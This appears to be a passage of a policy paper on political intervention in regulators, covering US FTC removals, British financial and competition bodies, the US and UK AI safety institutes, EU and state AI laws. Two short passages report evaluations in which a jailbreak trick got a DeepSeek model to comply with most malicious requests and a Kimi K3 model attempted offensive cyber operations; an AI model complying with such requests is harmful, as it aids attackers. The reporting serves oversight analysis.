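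Party affiliation therefore explains the choice of targets better than rule-making power does. At the FTC, the previous chair's resignation had left two Republicans and two Democrats, so the commission could deadlock. Removing the Democrats gave the president's party control over all of the FTC's rules, investigations and lawsuits. The dismissal letters did not single out any of these.

The Court decided a second removal case, *Trump v. Cook*, on the same day. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations about her mortgages, which she denied. The Court held that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. By five votes to four, the justices also upheld the legal protection of the bank's governors. Troutman Energy Report's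 *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) quotes the chief justice's view that the Founders believed "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference". The attempt to dismiss Cook shows that politicians sometimes interfere even where independence has a strong credibility rationale and the president's own order exempts monetary policy from review.

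The majority in *Slaughter* also disputed that protection from the president makes an agency independent. They argued that it often makes the agency more dependent on Congress, which controls its budget and powers. This is a fair objection to any measure of independence that counts only one source of political control. But Congress keeps its own means of influence when the president can dismiss an agency's leaders, so the objection does not show that the agency becomes freer.

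In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of unsettling more than a century of law and asked why only a body that influences monetary policy deserved an exception. She and Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, both suggested that Congress might never have given the commissions such broad powers without protecting their members. If they are right, American lawmakers saw strong protection as a condition of strong powers. The commissions have now lost the protection but still have the powers. Gorsuch noted that Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take the powers back, since a president is unlikely to give them up.

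### Britain's abandoned power over financial rules

In Britain, ministers sought more control over financial regulators just as those regulators were about to gain more rule-making power. While Britain was in the EU, much of its financial regulation came from EU law. After Britain left, the government planned to repeal that law and let two regulators replace much of it with their own rules. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees markets and the treatment of customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers. Both adopt binding rules without a minister's approval.

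In 2022, the Treasury proposed a power to direct either regulator to make, change or revoke a rule when ministers thought the public interest required it. Journalists called it a "call-in" power. The government did not include it in the Financial Services and Markets Bill introduced in July, but ministers later said they would add it. Senior Bank of England officials warned that it would damage the regulators' independence and London's reputation as a financial centre. The government dropped the idea in November.

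The regulators' rule-making power clearly prompted this intervention. The proposal concerned general rules, not cases against particular firms, and it accompanied a transfer of rule-making to the regulators. At the time, ministers also wanted looser capital requirements for insurers than the Prudential Regulation Authority did. Both conditions in the setter model were therefore present, since the regulators were gaining power over the text and disagreed with ministers about what it should say.

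But ministers asked for an open legal power to override the rules, whereas Ruffing describes informal involvement in an agency's daily work. An override might have replaced private pressure or made it more effective. The government withdrew the proposal, so we can't tell from this case which would have happened.

The warnings about London's reputation closely follow Majone's credibility argument, and the government did retreat, but ministers still gained more influence over the regulators' agenda. The Act Parliament passed in 2023 gave both regulators a secondary objective to support economic growth and international competitiveness, and allowed the Treasury to require them to review existing rules. The regulators still decide what their rules contain.

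### The replacement of a competition chair

In January 2025, the British government replaced Marcus Bokkerink as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) less than halfway through his five-year term. The CMA investigates mergers and anti-competitive conduct. Ministers appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said publicly that the government wanted someone who shared its strategic direction of putting economic growth first.

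The CMA had just gained a power that resembles rule-making. Since 1 January 2025, it has been able to impose conduct requirements on any of the largest technology companies that it has investigated and found to hold a strong and lasting position in a digital market. Bokkerink left three weeks later, but the timing is weak evidence that the episode was a response to the new power, because the CMA had not yet imposed any requirements.

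Ministers complained about the CMA's enforcement and its general attitude. They worried that strict merger control discouraged investment, and in late 2024 the prime minister had asked a range of regulators, with very different powers, to propose ways of supporting growth. Replacing the chair was also an indirect way to change merger decisions, since independent panel members decide the in-depth cases. The chair leads the board, which sets priorities and policy, so ministers could affect the CMA's direction without intervening in any case. Staff could also see from the change what the government expected.

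Gurr's background raises the separate question of independence from industry. Critics objected that a former Amazon executive would lead an authority with new powers over large technology companies. His career alone does not show that he favoured such companies or that ministers chose him for that reason.

Earlier disputes over competition authorities had similar causes. Hanretty and Koop describe how a Labour government declined to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, one of the CMA's predecessors, in 2000. A newspaper reported that some observers thought the real reason was his refusal to open inquiries for political purposes. Portugal's government declined to reappoint the chair of its competition authority after he quarrelled with ministers over action against former state-owned utilities. In both disputes, politicians and regulators disagreed about which companies the authority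 should pursue, so giving up the power to write rules would not have prevented either conflict.

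## Are AI institutes without rule-making power left alone?

A lack of rule-making power evidently does not protect AI safety institutes from political intervention. They test models and give advice, which ministers can ignore, so governments should have little reason to interfere with them if power over rules is what attracts intervention. Yet in 2026, according to press reports, the White House removed the head of the American institute, stopped it from publishing its assessments and began to manage some of its staff. The British institute has just as little legal power but has faced less intervention. There is much better evidence that politicians have redirected these institutes than that they have changed a test result.

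### Two institutes without a law of their own

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament has never passed a law to establish it, so ministers can change its mission or close it without new legislation. It cannot compel companies to hand over their models, so it gets access before release only if they agree.

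In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, narrowed the mission of the UK's AI Safety Institute with an announcement and renamed it the AI Security Institute. He kept its research on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, added a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The US AI Safety Institute began in much the same way. The Commerce Department created it under President Biden and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its duties include testing American and foreign models and coordinating other agencies' work on AI risks, but Congress has not written those duties into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI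 the AI agency we need* explains.

The word "safety" has disappeared from both names. The American centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes an order of 29 September in which President Trump told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. The centre probably changed its name because of that order.

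| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce Department, through its measurement laboratory |
| Founding law | None | None |
| Power to bind companies | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Yearly funding | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a temporary loan |

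The British figure is an estimate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the British budget at about eight times the American centre's regular $10 million. Transformer includes the loan and puts the ratio at almost six. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

### How the White House tightened its hold on CAISI

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked for the AI company Anthropic, became head of CAISI in April 2026 and left the post four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was feuding with the company at the time. Nobody has linked his removal to a test result, and CAISI had no power to make rules.

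Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna (2026), the leading Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted both men. But a Commerce Department official indicated that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Burns's removal is therefore stronger evidence of intervention than Fall's departure. The head of the measurement laboratory became acting director after Fall, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

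The most direct restriction on CAISI's work came in June. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that instructed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article, which first appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* and relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, adds that CAISI kept testing models for the government.

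The same people described a struggle over who would evaluate AI models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing influence. A national security memo from the same week named security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats.

Officials also had a respectable reason for secrecy, because a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepted this concern in a letter to the White House and asked only that it let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In May, White House officials had also told CAISI to remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The security concern is less convincing in this case, because the announcement was about the existence of the agreements, which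 the companies' rivals and foreign governments could already have read about.

OpenAI sided with CAISI and asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. The executive order mainly moved testing towards security officials rather than reducing it, and analysts told the *Wall Street Journal* that companies might worry that those officials would delay their models. CAISI's civilian staff had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration.

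In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. The officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Lutnick, the responsible minister, had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier, so the White House was involved in running it before the June halt.

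In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press account in which two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios, at least, had told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026). An advisory body may welcome more direct access to decision-makers, even if it gives up some independence to get it.

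The centre's future also depends on the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. The force answers to the president and his chief of staff. None of its leaders is from the centre, and it could recommend enlarging the centre's role or giving more of that role to others.

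The companies are arranging their own checks under the voluntary accord they signed with the president in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reported in early December that they had promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year and wanted the independent committee overseeing these checks to meet by 31 January 2027. The government has not said how it will monitor compliance. If officials come to rely on private auditors, the centre could become less important without anyone interfering in its work.

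### Has anyone interfered with individual findings?

Changing an institute's mission is different from interfering with its findings. Ministers who tell an institute to study cyberattacks instead of bias are setting priorities for a government body, and its staff may still report honestly what they find. Interfering with a finding means changing, withholding or delaying it because someone in power dislikes it.

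CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal* reports that, according to health officials, the administration repeatedly refused to let the journal of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, publish three finished studies on bird flu. The administration had paused most health communications, but it kept holding back these studies as the pause began to lift. It also ordered research on the health risks of wildfires, days after President Trump had criticised California's governor over his handling of fires. The scientists had not planned to publish anything on wildfires that week.

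The halt at CAISI was broader and is weaker evidence of motive. Officials stopped its assessments as a group, apparently without regard to what each one contained. This kept the public from learning the results, but it doesn't show that officials objected to any of them.

Khanna's letter comes closest to an allegation about particular findings. He cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. The centre had published such results in 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison. The administration had asked for this work in its own AI Action Plan.

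Officials may have told the staff to leave the results out, or the staff may have stopped running those tests or kept the results internal. Results that made Chinese models look bad would have suited the administration, so avoiding political embarrassment is not an obvious motive. Lutnick had used the 2025 evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates". Khanna asked him to say by 1 September whether the centre would test for propaganda again.

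The DeepSeek evaluation also contained technical results. When testers used a common trick to get past the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, and the American models with 8 per cent. There is no sign that Lutnick influenced these numbers, but his statement raises the subtler concern that a government can get favourable findings from honest testers, without altering any numbers, by choosing what they study. For instance, it can order a study of its rival's weaknesses and no equally public study of its own companies' models.

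The halt also had at least one exception. In July the American measurement laboratory's website carried a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by CAISI and the British institute. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials may have allowed this report because it concerned a Chinese model, because the British were partners in it, or because the halt covered only some kinds of assessment. If the first explanation is right, the administration was selecting reports by their subject, which comes closer to interfering with findings. One exception is not enough to establish which explanation is right.

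ABC News reports that critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings, but the critics cite no case of this happening. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because interference can go unreported. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that staff at three health agencies had seen what they regarded as political interference but had not reported it, some because they feared retaliation and others because they did not know how. The agencies had logged no formal complaints between 2010 and 2021, according to Axios' *Political interference underreported at federal health agencies, watchdog says*.

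Interference would be even harder to detect in classified AI tests, because outsiders cannot compare the internal results with a published version. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September. By contrast, the researchers who studied EU agencies could read the minutes of board meetings.

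### Easy to redirect, or free because they bind nobody?

An adviser's findings may stay independent because nobody has to obey them. CAISI's staff kept testing models throughout the disputes of 2026. When the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which came from a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders. On this account, CAISI had some independence, and officials did not need to change its results because they could decide without them.

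The basic setter model doesn't explain the publication halt, because it gives politicians no reason to silence an adviser they can ignore without harm to themselves. But ignoring advice may hurt them once it is public. Suppose an institute finds that a model can help its users attack power grids, and the minister would prefer to do nothing. She loses nothing by ignoring a private report, but if the institute publishes it, voters may blame her for her inaction, which is as bad for her as a rule 15 points from her ideal. Because no law protects the institute, she can stop publication with a phone call and lose only 2 points, so she does. If a statute required publication, stopping it might lose her 20 points, and she would let the institute publish.

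A minister has less to gain from intervening in a weak institute than in a well-protected regulator that drafts rules, but she can also do it more easily. The institute's lack of power over rules is therefore not enough to predict which of the two would face more intervention.

The events at CAISI fit this account reasonably well. Lutnick needed no legislation to rename it, the White House needed no legal grounds to ask Burns to resign, and an instruction was enough to stop the reports. Pressure also grew as testing became more relevant to decisions about which models companies could release. But models were also becoming more dangerous, and that alone could have drawn in security officials, just as a banking crisis might explain the Commission's close attention to a financial agency.

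Weak legal protection does not make intervention inevitable. British ministers have the same freedom to redirect their country's institute, and they used it in February 2025, but no comparable removal of a director or halt to publication has followed. In the documents they publish with new models, Anthropic and OpenAI have both listed vulnerabilities that the institute found, so some of its findings reach the public through the companies rather than through a minister. The British government also has less at stake in any one release, since most of the leading developers are American.

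The institute's good relations with the government may also make it less independent. Transformer attributes part of the institute's influence to its close links with the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, as interim director. An institute this close to ministers may learn what they want without being told. On Hanretty and Koop's definition, it would lose independence if it then adjusted its work to suit them. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but the absence of open conflict doesn't rule it out.

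CAISI's treatment is a clear counterexample to the idea that politicians leave advisory bodies alone. It is weaker evidence against Ruffing's argument, which compares agencies that have drafting power with agencies that don't. If Congress gave CAISI the power to draft binding rules, the White House might interfere even more. One centre under one administration isn't enough to tell how much of the interference comes from the lack of legal protection and how much from this president's general approach to independent bodies, under which members of both advisory and rule-making commissions have lost their jobs.

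Some members of Congress want to give the centre a legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and have the centre license the private organisations that audit AI models. Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate the centre from political influence. South Korea may offer a test of this, because its AI law provides for a safety research institute, but that law took effect only in January 2026.

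Relying on the statute alone is risky, as the case of a Pentagon testing office shows. The office reviews new weapons independently and is legally required to put its annual reports online. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office removed them all from public view, including some that had been available for years. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered cuts of about 74 per cent to the office's staff and nearly 80 per cent to its budget. Still, the law gave critics in Congress a firmer complaint than Budd had about CAISI, because they could cite a duty to publish, while he could only make a request.

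## Which AI regulators can start binding rules, and who can stop them?

No AI regulator yet works like the EU's financial agencies, which are separate from the Commission and send it draft rules that it must adopt or return. In late 2026, the bodies with the most power over AI rules are part of the executives they would need independence from. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, and New York's AI office will open in January 2027 inside a department whose head the governor appoints. Ruffing's claim is therefore hard to test on AI, because politicians can steer their own departments without informal pressure.

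The arrangements differ most clearly in who can change the computing threshold in laws on frontier models. These laws usually apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and someone has to decide whether that threshold still covers the right models as training methods change. In the EU, the Commission can change it, while in California only the legislature can. A bill before Congress would leave the decision to a new cabinet secretary.

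### The EU's AI Office has no separate existence

The EU's 2024 AI Act leaves many details to later rules, which AI Office staff draft and the Commission adopts. The Office has no legal personality or governing board, and the Commission chooses its head. A commissioner who dislikes a draft can have the staff rewrite it, as in any other Commission department. The Office therefore sets the agenda only informally and has no formal independence.

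The Commission is a formal agenda-setter when it adopts delegated acts. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers of models in this category have extra safety duties. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, either the European Parliament or the Council could block the change, as they can with a financial standard, but neither could set a different number. Parliament would need a majority of all its members to object, and the Council would need a qualified majority. They can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold.

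Implementing acts give national governments more say over the wording. The Commission presents its draft to a committee of national officials and can revise it during the discussion. A qualified majority against the draft blocks it, unless the Commission succeeds in an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually adopt the text. The European Parliament has no veto and can only object that the Commission has exceeded its powers.

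Independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, and hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups commented. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline. Developers can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but those that sign can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

The experts could not force the Commission to accept their text. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could write common rules itself, through an implementing act, if the code was late or inadequate. But the developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, so the Commission had little time to write an alternative. This deadline probably gave the experts more influence than their legal position alone did.

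Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code before it was finished. The timing fits the idea that intervening early takes less effort, but the code was voluntary, the experts who drafted it had no formal agenda-setting power, and the United States was not one of the Commission's political principals. The letter alone doesn't show that the experts changed anything in response.

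The Act also has the Commission select a scientific panel of independent experts, who may not take instructions from anyone. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then investigate the model or place it in the systemic-risk category, but it doesn't have to. The panel can therefore set the agenda only informally, though it has some formal independence. The AI Office has no formal independence, even though it takes part in exercising real power.

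### Enforcement and foreign pressure

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Each decision applies to one company, but the early ones will also show other developers how the Commission interprets the Act's general wording.

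The Commission also negotiates trade for the EU, so a foreign government can offer it something in return for lenient enforcement. *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that this exposes the Commission to blackmail. In August 2025 President Trump threatened sanctions against officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In December the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the United States.

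These threats concerned platforms, and they are evidence of pressure but not that the pressure worked. Bruegel's example of trade threats that did work is from 2012, when the Commission gave up applying its emissions trading system to flights from outside the EU. A similar retreat on AI could be harder to see, since the Commission could assign fewer staff to investigations.

Bruegel proposes an independent authority that would audit algorithms, find and punish violations, and check that companies correct them. The Commission would keep the decisions that require more discretion, such as which platforms fall under the strictest rules. Bruegel thinks this division could satisfy the *Meroni* limits on delegation. If the Commission could no longer trade enforcement for a better deal, foreign governments would gain nothing by threatening it. The change would also remove a temptation to enforce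 the rules too harshly against foreign companies to help European ones.

This is Majone's credibility argument applied to foreign governments, and it has the same weakness. The threats become useless only if everyone believes the Commission cannot influence the authority. The Commission has influenced financial agencies that are legally separate from it, and it could probably influence this authority too. A foreign government could also threaten the authority's officials directly.

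Bruegel acknowledges that a more autonomous body may be less accountable, and that one outside the Commission would have less influence on new legislation, which could make the Commission's proposals worse. The second disadvantage resembles Ruffing's trade-off, except that here officials would gain influence by working inside the Commission or independence by working outside it. Bruegel considers the current pressure serious enough to justify accepting both. That judgement is easier to defend for enforcement than for rule-making, because the authority would not draft the rules, so the Commission would have less reason to interfere in its daily work.

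### New York's power to adopt rules

Of the three American states with frontier AI laws, New York will have the strongest power to make rules for frontier models. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". The office reports to the department's superintendent, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The governor appoints the superintendent with the state Senate's consent.

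The office won't control the most important numbers, because legislators wrote them into the Act. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. If the office thought 72 hours was too short, it could only recommend a longer deadline in the yearly report it must send to the governor and legislative leaders from 2028.

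Within those limits, the office can still add to what companies must do. According to PolicyRisk, it could require follow-up reports after an incident, for example, or require companies to send it their safety frameworks. The office can also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's. It therefore has full rule-making power over how the Act works, but only informal agenda-setting power over changes to the Act itself.

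Two features could make the office harder for politicians to influence. The largest developers must pay a proportional share of its operating costs, so it depends less on general state revenue, though the levy may also give them a reason to complain to politicians about the office's size. The attorney general, whom New Yorkers elect separately, sues companies for the most serious violations, so a governor who influenced the office would not control all enforcement.

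Governor Kathy Hochul shaped New York's law before the office existed. When she signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved it on the condition that legislators pass amendments she had agreed with them. A governor can normally only sign or veto a bill, but this deal let her change one. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law closer to California's and created the rule-making office, which the governor's appointee would supervise.

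### Recommendations and auditors in California and Illinois

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It gives its administering agency no broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine point out. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether legislators should update definitions such as "frontier model". If the computing threshold stops covering dangerous models, the department can recommend a change, but legislators have to pass a new law to make it.

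A January 2026 version of California's SB 813 would have created a separate AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency, whose secretary the governor appoints.

By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors that it recognises as competent to assess AI risks. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending that recognition. Before settling the criteria, it must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

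The agency can set the criteria without anyone else's approval, but they bind only auditors who want the state's recognition, and no developer has to hire one. The criteria could still affect developers indirectly, because a court deciding whether an AI system caused harm can consider an audit done under a recognised standard. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reported when Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills.

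Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. Illinois is the first state to do this, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The responsible state agency reports on incidents and recommends updates to the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The agency is therefore an informal agenda-setter on the Act's main duties.

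The Illinois agency also decides, in consultation with the attorney general, which federal requirements are close enough to the state's to replace them. Dharia and Borgia (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, explain that a federal standard qualifies only if it also requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. Whether two sets of rules are "substantially equivalent" is partly a matter of judgement, and companies would save money if the agency decided they were. A governor who wanted to help companies without changing the law might press the agency to decide that way.

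### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government did not create the state bodies and can't dismiss their leaders, but it can try to remove or weaken the laws they apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws also became ineligible for some federal broadband money.

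The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to prepare a statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws. On 1 July 2026, two days after the Supreme Court confirmed that the president could dismiss its members, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on such a statement. The president had put a subject on the agenda of a commission that Congress designed to be independent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

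In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notices to the public, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. Federal pressure may have contributed, but legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, before the executive order, so they had doubts of their own.

The clearest intervention at the drafting stage came in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a state House committee passed it without dissent. On 12 February a White House office wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal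 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to reintroduce it. Opposing the White House evidently did not end his political career, as he won a primary for a state Senate seat in June with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

The Utah case supports one part of the agenda-setting argument, that stopping a draft early can take very little effort. The White House wrote a letter, whereas overriding an enacted law would have required a lawsuit or an act of Congress. But the case doesn't suggest that rule-making power attracts intervention. The White House opposed the duties that legislators wanted to place on companies, and it would have had the same reason to object if no state agency had any power over rules.

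Congress has struggled to agree on overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A House draft of June 2026 included a shorter version (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed it.

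Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill in July. Their FRONTIER Act would set national requirements for developers of the most advanced models. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering transparency about risks, third-party audits or incident reporting. New York's office would work mainly in those areas, so the bill could greatly reduce the value of the office's rule-making power before the office has used it.

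In November Trahan proposed instead that federal requirements be a minimum, with states free to keep stricter ones. New York's office could then add to the national rules, and a company that disliked its plans would have to persuade New York politicians because federal law would no longer block them. State politicians may therefore have little reason to interfere with the office unless the federal requirements are a minimum rather than a maximum.

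The outcome was undecided in early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes and that she might proceed without him. The bipartisan National Governors Association has called for a national framework that leaves states room to protect consumers, workers and children. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the governors would leave national and international risks to the federal government. That division might help Utah regulate chatbots for children more than it would help New York regulate catastrophic risks.

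### A national regulator for the United States?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, the most powerful regulator proposed in any current American bill. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could set safety requirements and inspect models, and companies would need its authorisation to develop or release advanced ones. The House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the department's secretary would adjust this threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

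The department would have full rule-making power but little protection from the president, who can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a board of experts to give the department independent scientific advice. The board would be an informal agenda-setter whose advice the secretary could ignore.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules. In the setter model, this almost complete stop would be the fallback. A president who wanted development to continue would prefer nearly any rule to the pause, and so would have a strong reason to appoint a sympathetic secretary who issued lenient rules quickly. A president who preferred the pause could leave posts unfilled. Either could decide AI policy through staffing, without editing the draft rules.

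The bill is unlikely to become law soon. It is in committee in both chambers, and President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in safety requirements for frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any laws as uncertain. Representatives from both parties have also published an outline of a separate safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

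### Britain's proposed AI regulator

Britain has no dedicated AI regulator. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for one on 14 September 2026. Its chair, Alex Sobel, says in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that a single regulator should set policy, monitor performance and have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the regulator would be independent and set up by statute, and could set codes of practice and transparency requirements and impose sanctions.

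A power to set codes could mean the power to propose them (formal agenda-setting power) or to adopt them alone (full rule-making power). Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has the first kind. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, it drafts codes for online platforms and submits them to a minister, who must lay them before Parliament unless she directs Ofcom to change them. She can do so only in exceptional circumstances and for reasons such as national security or public safety. Parliament can then reject a code. If an AI law copied this procedure, the new regulator would resemble the EU's financial agencies more than any existing AI body does. If the regulator could adopt codes alone, ministers would have to influence it through appointments, funding or its legal objectives.

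Other proposals would grant different amounts of power. Lord Chris Holmes' *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025) promotes a private member's bill with an AI Authority that would monitor and evaluate the regulatory framework, a role closer to advice. The Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign, wants a watchdog that could block the use of an AI system. MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reports that it would be independent of government and industry and answer to Parliament. Parliament would then replace ministers as the watchdog's political overseer, but parliamentary committees can also put pressure on a regulator.

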